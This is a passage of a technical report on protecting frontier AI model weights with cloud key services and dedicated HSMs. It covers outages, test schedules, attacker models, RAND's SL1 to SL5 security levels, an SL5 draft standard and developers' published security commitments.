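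The quorum doesn't protect against every deletion. Google warns that deleting the project that contains an instance makes the instance's keys unrecoverable, and recommends placing a lien on the project to block its deletion.

### When the link to a custom key store breaks

With a custom key store, loading the weights depends on AWS KMS, the customer's HSMs and the connection between them. AWS KMS logs in to a CloudHSM cluster as a crypto user called kmsuser. If someone locks that account with repeated wrong passwords, or changes the network rules around the cluster, every root key in the store can become unusable even though all the HSMs are working. AWS's 99.999% availability commitment excludes failures that result from custom key stores. The CloudHSM agreement still covers the cluster, but not the customer's configuration mistakes.

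An external key store adds a network link, a proxy and an external HSM, any of which can fail. If each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, all three work together about 99.7% of the time. That means about 130 minutes of downtime a month, before counting any failure of AWS KMS itself. In its *Cloud External Key Manager Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, Google promises 99.9% availability for its equivalent service, which is less than it promises for keys in its own HSMs.

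A second proxy and a second network link help only if they don't share a building, power supply or configuration file with the first ones. The developer can also encrypt each data key under an ordinary AWS KMS key as a fallback, but this fallback would be unsuitable if a law or contract requires the root key to stay outside AWS.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On 18 July 2025, many Google Cloud services in the us-east1 region slowed down or returned errors. Google's preliminary explanation was a procedural mistake during planned hardware maintenance in one data centre. Engineers moved traffic away from the affected clusters and restored the hardware. Pingoru's *Google Cloud Outage History* lists the incident as lasting 2 hours 5 minutes from when Pingoru detected it. Google's notice, which IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2025) reproduces, gives a start time 36 minutes earlier.

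Google listed Cloud KMS, Cloud HSM and Cloud External Key Manager among the affected services. Keeping root keys in outside HSMs evidently didn't protect External Key Manager from the outage. Single-tenant Cloud HSM hadn't launched yet, but the outage would probably have affected it too, because it uses the shared service's servers and permission system. IsDown's list also includes Google's identity and access system and its private networks.

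An HSM that the developer's machines contact directly wouldn't have needed Google's permission system, but it would still have needed a working network. It would also have been of little use if the machines couldn't read the encrypted weights from cloud storage, which IsDown lists as affected, unless they kept encrypted copies on local disks.

The other providers' dedicated services have similar dependencies:

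| Service | Needs the provider's identity system to unwrap? | Other dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Managed HSM | Yes, Entra ID | Azure's network and the pool's enclaves |
| AWS CloudHSM, used directly | No | The customer's private network; AWS's control system to replace HSMs |
| Azure Cloud HSM | No | The customer's private network |
| AWS KMS with a custom key store | Yes | AWS KMS, the HSMs and the connection between them |

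CloudHSM therefore has an advantage in an outage that affects only the identity system. That advantage disappears if the loading machine fetches the HSM password from a service that uses the same identity system, as many do.

In October 2026, a power failure hit a facility that hosts one zone of Google's europe-west2 region in London, according to Google Cloud (2026). DrDroid (2026) reproduces Google's preliminary report, which describes errors and timeouts in multiple services in the region for 6 hours 10 minutes. An auditor should check the final report to see whether Cloud KMS was affected. Either way, losing one zone can disrupt services across a region, so a multi-zone cluster does not replace a second region.

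### Test schedule

Microsoft tells customers they don't need to test regional failover for a replicated Managed HSM, because Azure manages it. But the developer's own network rules, cached addresses and loading software can still prevent a machine from using the second region.

| When | Exercise | How to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 seconds | Unwrap a test data key in each region | The result is correct and arrives within five seconds |
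| Daily | Check the latest backup and the number of working HSMs | The backup is recent and no HSM is missing |
| Every 90 days | Refresh the Google instance, using different signers each time and including the spare key | The disableDate moves 120 days ahead |
| Every 90 days | Have each holder of a security domain key decrypt a test message offline | Enough holders succeed to form a quorum |
| Every six months | Block access to one zone, then to the main region, and load a checkpoint each time | The load succeeds, and a request without attestation still fails |
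| Yearly | Rebuild the HSM from its backup in another region, without help from the people who normally run it | The rebuilt HSM unwraps a test data key within the developer's time limit |

A developer can test the key service by unwrapping a key every 20 seconds. This makes about 134,000 requests in a 31-day month, which costs 40 cents on AWS KMS. The test also produces a log that the developer can use to claim credits for outages. Google counts an outage only if it receives at least ten valid requests during that time, so a developer who loads weights once a day might otherwise have nothing to claim.

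On Google's single-tenant service, the administrators should practise disabling and enabling the instance before any weights depend on it. On CloudHSM, the developer can simulate a device failure by deleting one HSM from the cluster and adding it back.

The yearly rebuild temporarily creates a second working copy of the root key, so the test HSM needs the same access controls as the real one. The developer should delete the test HSM afterwards. On Azure, Microsoft keeps charging for a deleted Managed HSM until someone purges it or its retention period ends, so the developer should set the test HSM's retention period to the minimum of seven days and leave purge protection off for that HSM only.

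## What dedicated hardware adds against each attacker

A thief can get readable weights by stealing the encrypted files and the data key that decrypts them, or by copying the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them. Dedicated hardware can hinder only the theft of the data key, and it works far better against some thieves than others.

For each of seven attackers, the table shows how moving from a shared service to dedicated hardware changes the route through the key service. "Exposes" means that the change gives the attacker something extra to exploit.

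| Attacker | Main obstacle in a shared service | Dedicated partition | Customer-owned device, contacted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | The permission check and the HSM's firmware | Delays | Blocks |
| Intruder with valid developer credentials | The developer's key policy | No effect, or exposes the root key if it is extractable | Same |
| Malicious developer employee | The developer's control over policy changes | Delays if a quorum applies; exposes new administrator accounts | Same, with more administrators |
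| Provider insider | The provider's quorum rules | Delays | Blocks, unless the insider can reach the loading machines |
| Attacker controlling the key-service software | Very little | Blocks on AWS CloudHSM used directly; delays on Azure Managed HSM; no effect on Google's service | Blocks |
| Someone with physical access to the HSM | Tamper response | No effect | Depends on the building |
| Compromised HSM supplier | The provider's own checks | No effect | Delays if the developer adds a second supplier |

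### Another tenant

An attacker who rents an account in the developer's cloud region needs the encrypted files, the encrypted data key and a way to use the developer's root key to steal a checkpoint. In a shared service, using the root key requires defeating the permission check or running hostile code inside an HSM to extract the common wrapping key.

Google's single-tenant service has its own wrapping key but still relies on the shared permission check. Machines that connect directly to CloudHSM don't go through the provider's permission check, but a tenant with a partition on the same board could exploit a firmware flaw. A customer-owned device prevents attacks through either the shared permission check or a shared board.

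The attacker still has to get the encrypted files. Someone who got them with an employee's credentials can often use the same credentials to unwrap the data key, so they have no reason to attack an HSM. Whether the HSM is shared or dedicated matters most against an attacker who got the files some other way, perhaps through a flaw in the storage service, and has no permission to use the root key.

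Dedicated hardware also protects the developer from attacks aimed at someone else. A thief who extracts a regional wrapping key to steal a bank's data could use it against every other customer in the region. But a frontier developer is likely to be a target itself, so it gains less from this protection than most companies do.

### Stolen credentials and dishonest employees

An intruder with a server's credentials can make valid requests for the data key whether the HSM is shared or dedicated. Moving from AWS KMS to CloudHSM can make the key easier to steal, because the developer loses AWS KMS's built-in attestation check.

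An employee starts with more access than an intruder. Some employees can read weights as part of their job, and others can edit the key policy or change the loading program. CloudHSM's quorum approval can stop an employee from using a key alone. Google's quorum approval covers changes to the HSM instance but not the use of its keys. Neither would stop an employee who adds malicious code to the loading program, because the request to the HSM would still come from an approved machine.

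Dedicated services also need people to hold administrator accounts and backups, and a customer-owned device needs people to install firmware too. A thief could bribe or threaten any of these people.

RAND's main proposal against insiders is to restrict their access to the weights. For developers that want to withstand dishonest employees, it suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them freely on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them under an output limit. Some experts RAND interviewed thought that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or impractical.

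### Provider insiders and the provider's software

A direct connection to CloudHSM keeps data keys off AWS KMS's hosts, so a provider insider would have to get the weights another way. The insider could copy the HSM password from a loading machine's disk, or read the machine's memory after it has decrypted the weights.

Both routes remain open if the developer rents its loading machines from the same provider and doesn't use confidential computing. In that setup, a customer-owned HSM takes the root key away from the provider's key-service staff, but the staff who run the servers may still be able to reach the weights.

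An outsider who takes over the key-service software can do more damage. The attacker could request an unwrap under any customer's root key or record data keys as machines load their models. Recording would be harder to detect, because every request in the log would be genuine.

Google's single-tenant service relies on the same software as its shared one, so it offers little protection here. On Azure Managed HSM, the attacker would also need to run code in the enclaves or impersonate an authorised user. CloudHSM avoids the problem only if machines connect to it directly. With a custom or external key store, the HSM cannot distinguish a hijacked AWS KMS request from a real one.

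### The stolen Microsoft signing key

An attack on Microsoft in 2023 shows that a major provider can lose a key that many customers depend on. A hacking group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to read email from 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key signed tokens, which are short statements that a user has logged in, so the group could impersonate users without their passwords. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's email service accept its tokens for business and government accounts too.

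The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. It had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to an outage. Microsoft first suggested that the group had found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, but later said it had found no crash dump containing the key. The Board couldn't establish how the theft happened either.

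In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it now generated, stored and automatically replaced its token-signing keys in Azure Managed HSM, both for consumer accounts and for Entra ID, its identity service for organisations. In April 2025, it said that it had also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines.

Microsoft thus chose its own single-tenant service for some of its most valuable keys. That is good evidence that such keys belong in an HSM, but weaker evidence that the HSM needs to be dedicated. Microsoft is both provider and customer, so its choice is little evidence of whether another company should trust Microsoft. Much of the improvement also came from making the keys hard to copy and replacing them automatically, which shared HSMs can do too.

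Temporary access to the root key protecting model weights can also do more lasting damage than temporary access to a signing key. A thief can use a signing key to forge tokens, but the tokens expire, and Microsoft can invalidate all of them by retiring the key. If the thief briefly controls a root key instead, they can unwrap a data key that will decrypt the stolen checkpoint forever. However, a developer may deploy a new checkpoint only every few weeks, so it can require people to approve each deployment before the key service releases anything. That would be impossible for a login service, which has to sign tokens constantly.

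The theft also shows a limit of Managed HSM. Its enclaves rely on Entra ID to identify callers, so someone who stole an Entra ID signing key might be able to forge a token for a machine with permission to unwrap. The pool would accept that request even though it is single-tenant. CloudHSM, used directly, doesn't depend on such tokens.

### Physical access and HSM suppliers

Shared and dedicated HSMs have similar defences against a thief with tools. In a shared service, the thief could extract the common wrapping key from any HSM in the region. A dedicated cluster has only a few HSMs, but they protect the developer's root key. The physical security of a customer-owned device depends on the building that houses it, and a developer's office is probably less secure than a major provider's data centre.

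A thief who gets into the data centre may also have an easier target in the servers that run the model. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't protect against physical attacks. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), commercial threat models still exclude such attacks.

A compromised supplier could weaken the HSM before anyone installs it, for example by making its random numbers predictable so that an outsider could guess the root key. This has happened with other cryptographic equipment. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world.

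Moving from Google's shared service to a provider-owned dedicated service wouldn't reduce this risk, because Google's service and the dedicated services all use Marvell HSMs. Moving from AWS KMS to CloudHSM only replaces one supplier with another.

Thiergart and colleagues deal with a similar risk in network equipment. They require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between facilities. A developer could apply the same principle to a data key d by choosing a random string s of the same length and storing two encrypted halves under root keys r₁ and r₂:

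- e₁ = Encrypt(r₁, s)
- e₂ = Encrypt(r₂, d ⊕ s)

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and applying it twice with the same string restores the original. A loading machine that unwraps both halves computes d = s ⊕ (d ⊕ s), while someone with only one half learns nothing about d. If r₁ is in AWS KMS and r₂ is in an HSM from another manufacturer, neither a backdoor in one product nor control of the AWS KMS software is enough to steal the data key.

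Splitting the data key means both root keys are needed to unlock a checkpoint, whereas either one is enough in the backup arrangement. If each root key has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the data key has a 0.25% chance of exposure with the split and a 9.75% chance with the backup arrangement. But the split also needs both services to be working, so if each is available 99.9% of the time, loads would fail for about 86 minutes a month. The developer would have to write the code to split and recombine the key, and an intruder on the loading machine could still take the complete data key.

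### Thefts that leave the root key alone

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had received usable copies, and no key service was involved. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts one of these cases, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

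Attackers can also break into the machines that run models. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking control of clusters by exploiting Ray, a widely used program for spreading AI work across many computers. The attackers could then take any data and credentials those machines held. An intruder on a serving machine doesn't need a data key, because the weights are already decrypted there.

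Extra copies are another weakness. A researcher may save a decrypted checkpoint for debugging, or a backup system may copy it to a less secure server. A separate RAND list of recommended security controls includes regular backups of weights in secure locations. Each backup needs the same encryption and access rules as the original, because a thief will target the less protected copy.

A limit on how much data can leave the machines protects against several of these thefts. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but its output can't exceed 400 kilobytes an hour. That amounts to 3.5 GB a year, so copying a 4 TB checkpoint would take more than 1,100 years. RAND advises planning for an effective size at least ten times smaller, since compressed or partial weights can still be useful. At a tenth of the size, copying would still take over 110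 years.

Looser limits offer much less protection. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each receive 1 GB of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year. At the smaller effective size of 400 GB, they could copy the whole model in eight months.

Output limits can't protect a data key, because the key is only 32 bytes and would pass through a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in under a third of a second. If the encrypted files are in ordinary cloud storage, a thief could download them and would need to get only the key past the limit. A developer that relies on output limits therefore has to keep the encrypted files behind the same limit as the decrypted ones.

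### What RAND's security levels ask of key storage

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money they can devote to an operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the corresponding category. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical resources | Requirement for keys |
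|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypt weights with at least 128-bit strength |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Use 256-bit strength and keep all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's access | Keep keys on devices that no other organisation shares |
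| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Generate and store the key only inside a confidential enclave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Allow no way to recover a lost key |

A shared key service meets the requirement at SL2, and RAND gives Google's Keystore as an example. The strongest published support for dedicated hardware is at SL3, which applies to every device that stores weights or critical security information such as encryption keys. RAND specifically advises against the sharing of devices "common in cloud providers".

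Read literally, that rule excludes both shared services and a dedicated partition on a board that serves other customers. To claim SL3, a developer would need either its own HSM or written confirmation that it has the whole board to itself. RAND doesn't explain how much security this adds for HSMs in particular. The rule also covers ordinary servers, where sharing a machine is more dangerous because customers can run their own programs on it.

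At SL4, switching to a different HSM isn't enough, because the key must never exist outside the enclave that uses it. RAND also doubts that standard cloud services can provide the physical isolation it wants at this level, including at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

SL5 calls for new HSM-like devices that hold the weights and run the model inside, unless the weights stay on a completely isolated network. RAND wants the casing of these devices to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has only four levels, so nobody can certify a device to that requirement as written. The ban on key recovery also conflicts with ordinary precautions against losing a root key, such as keeping a second root key in another region. RAND would rather risk losing the encrypted weights than give a thief a second key to steal.

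RAND describes these benchmarks as guidance rather than a compliance standard. Its interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### The 2026 draft for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into more detailed requirements. The Task Force is a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

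The draft puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no external connections. Within that network, the machines that use the weights directly are in "weight enclaves", which are groups of isolated computers rather than regions of a processor. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave.

This design bans external connections, so it appears to rule out both the public regional endpoints of AWS KMS, Google Cloud KMS and Azure Key Vault and a dedicated HSM in a provider's ordinary cloud. A loading machine would need an external connection to reach any of them. A developer could install its own HSM inside the isolated network, or a provider might build a key service there.

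The draft makes three demands that bear directly on keys:

- Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. The system has to enforce this technically, for example by splitting secrets between them.
- AI accelerators must have their own protected key storage, which the host computer can't read. Data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator.
- The devices that encrypt traffic between facilities must meet at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

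The Level 3 requirement applies to network devices, so it doesn't show that a Level 3 HSM is enough for a root key. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough even for the network. They ask whether SL5 needs equipment that the US National Security Agency has certified as Type 1, a higher standard available to the government and its contractors.

Other open questions could matter more than the choice of HSM. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends on the main processor, whereas under the draft, the accelerator would control it. They also question whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

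### What developers have published

Frontier developers have published more about access to weights than about the keys that encrypt them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run on employees' devices, and early limits on outgoing network traffic. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't identify the key service that held the root key or say whether its HSMs were shared. Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs that year explains in detail how an enclave can obtain a key, but it presents a reference design and doesn't describe Anthropic's own systems.

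Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, criticises two other developers' commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo writes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A shared key service would meet RAND's requirement for keys at that level. Nevo also writes that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that significantly increase the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

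These criticisms concern version 2.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2025. Neither version specifies where the company keeps its root keys. DeepMind released a third version in September 2025, so an auditor should check the current policies.

An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents whether any of the three developers uses dedicated HSMs for its weights, who can change the key policy, or whether the key service requires attestation. Their absence isn't evidence of poor security, since RAND's SL4 recommendations include treating important details of the weight security system as sensitive. An auditor would have to ask for this information in confidence.

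### Where the effort protects most

RAND's experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely different attackers were to succeed with various methods. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

| Method | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
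|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws in access-control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting backdoors in access-control products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Dedicated HSMs do little about the first three methods. They help more against attacks that exploit flaws in a provider's access-control code, but the experts thought these attacks less likely to work than any of the first three methods for syndicates, insiders and state agencies. However, the experts assumed a target with only SL1 defences and scored each method by the most capable attacker in each category. The likelihoods would be different for a developer that has already trained its staff and removed stray copies.

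Nevo recommends hardening every interface to the weights, limiting the rate at which data can leave, and screening employees with access to sensitive systems. These measures address thefts in which the root key works as intended, though Nevo doesn't compare them with dedicated HSMs.

Dedicated HSMs are cheap by a frontier developer's standards and remove some risks that the developer can't otherwise control, such as a flaw in AWS KMS's hosts or Google's permission check. A direct connection to CloudHSM bypasses that software for about $2,400 a month, plus a few days of staff time. A developer that wants to follow RAND's SL3 benchmark also needs unshared hardware.

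How much this helps depends on what the developer has already fixed. If thefts by different routes are independent, and route i succeeds in a given year with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances are 10% for stolen credentials, 4% for a dishonest employee, 5% for a break-in on a serving machine, 0.5% for the provider's key-service software and 0.1% for another tenant. The combined chance is then 18.4%. A dedicated HSM that eliminated the last two risks would reduce the combined chance only to 17.9%, while attestation that halved the risk from stolen credentials would reduce the combined chance to 13.9%.

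If the developer had already cut each of the first three risks to 0.2%, the total would be 1.2%, and the same dedicated HSM would halve it to 0.6%. Dedicated hardware is therefore a poor substitute for controlling access, but it can be worth adding once access is tightly controlled. These figures also depend on the move not weakening any other protection. If the developer gave up attestation to use CloudHSM, the extra risk from stolen credentials could easily outweigh the gain.

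RAND's idea of independent security layers leads to a similar conclusion. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each must hold even if all the others fail. A dedicated HSM doesn't count as an independent layer if it accepts the loading machine's password, because an intruder who controls the machine also controls the HSM's responses. A hardware limit on outgoing data could count if the encrypted files are behind it, because it would still stop a thief who had every key.
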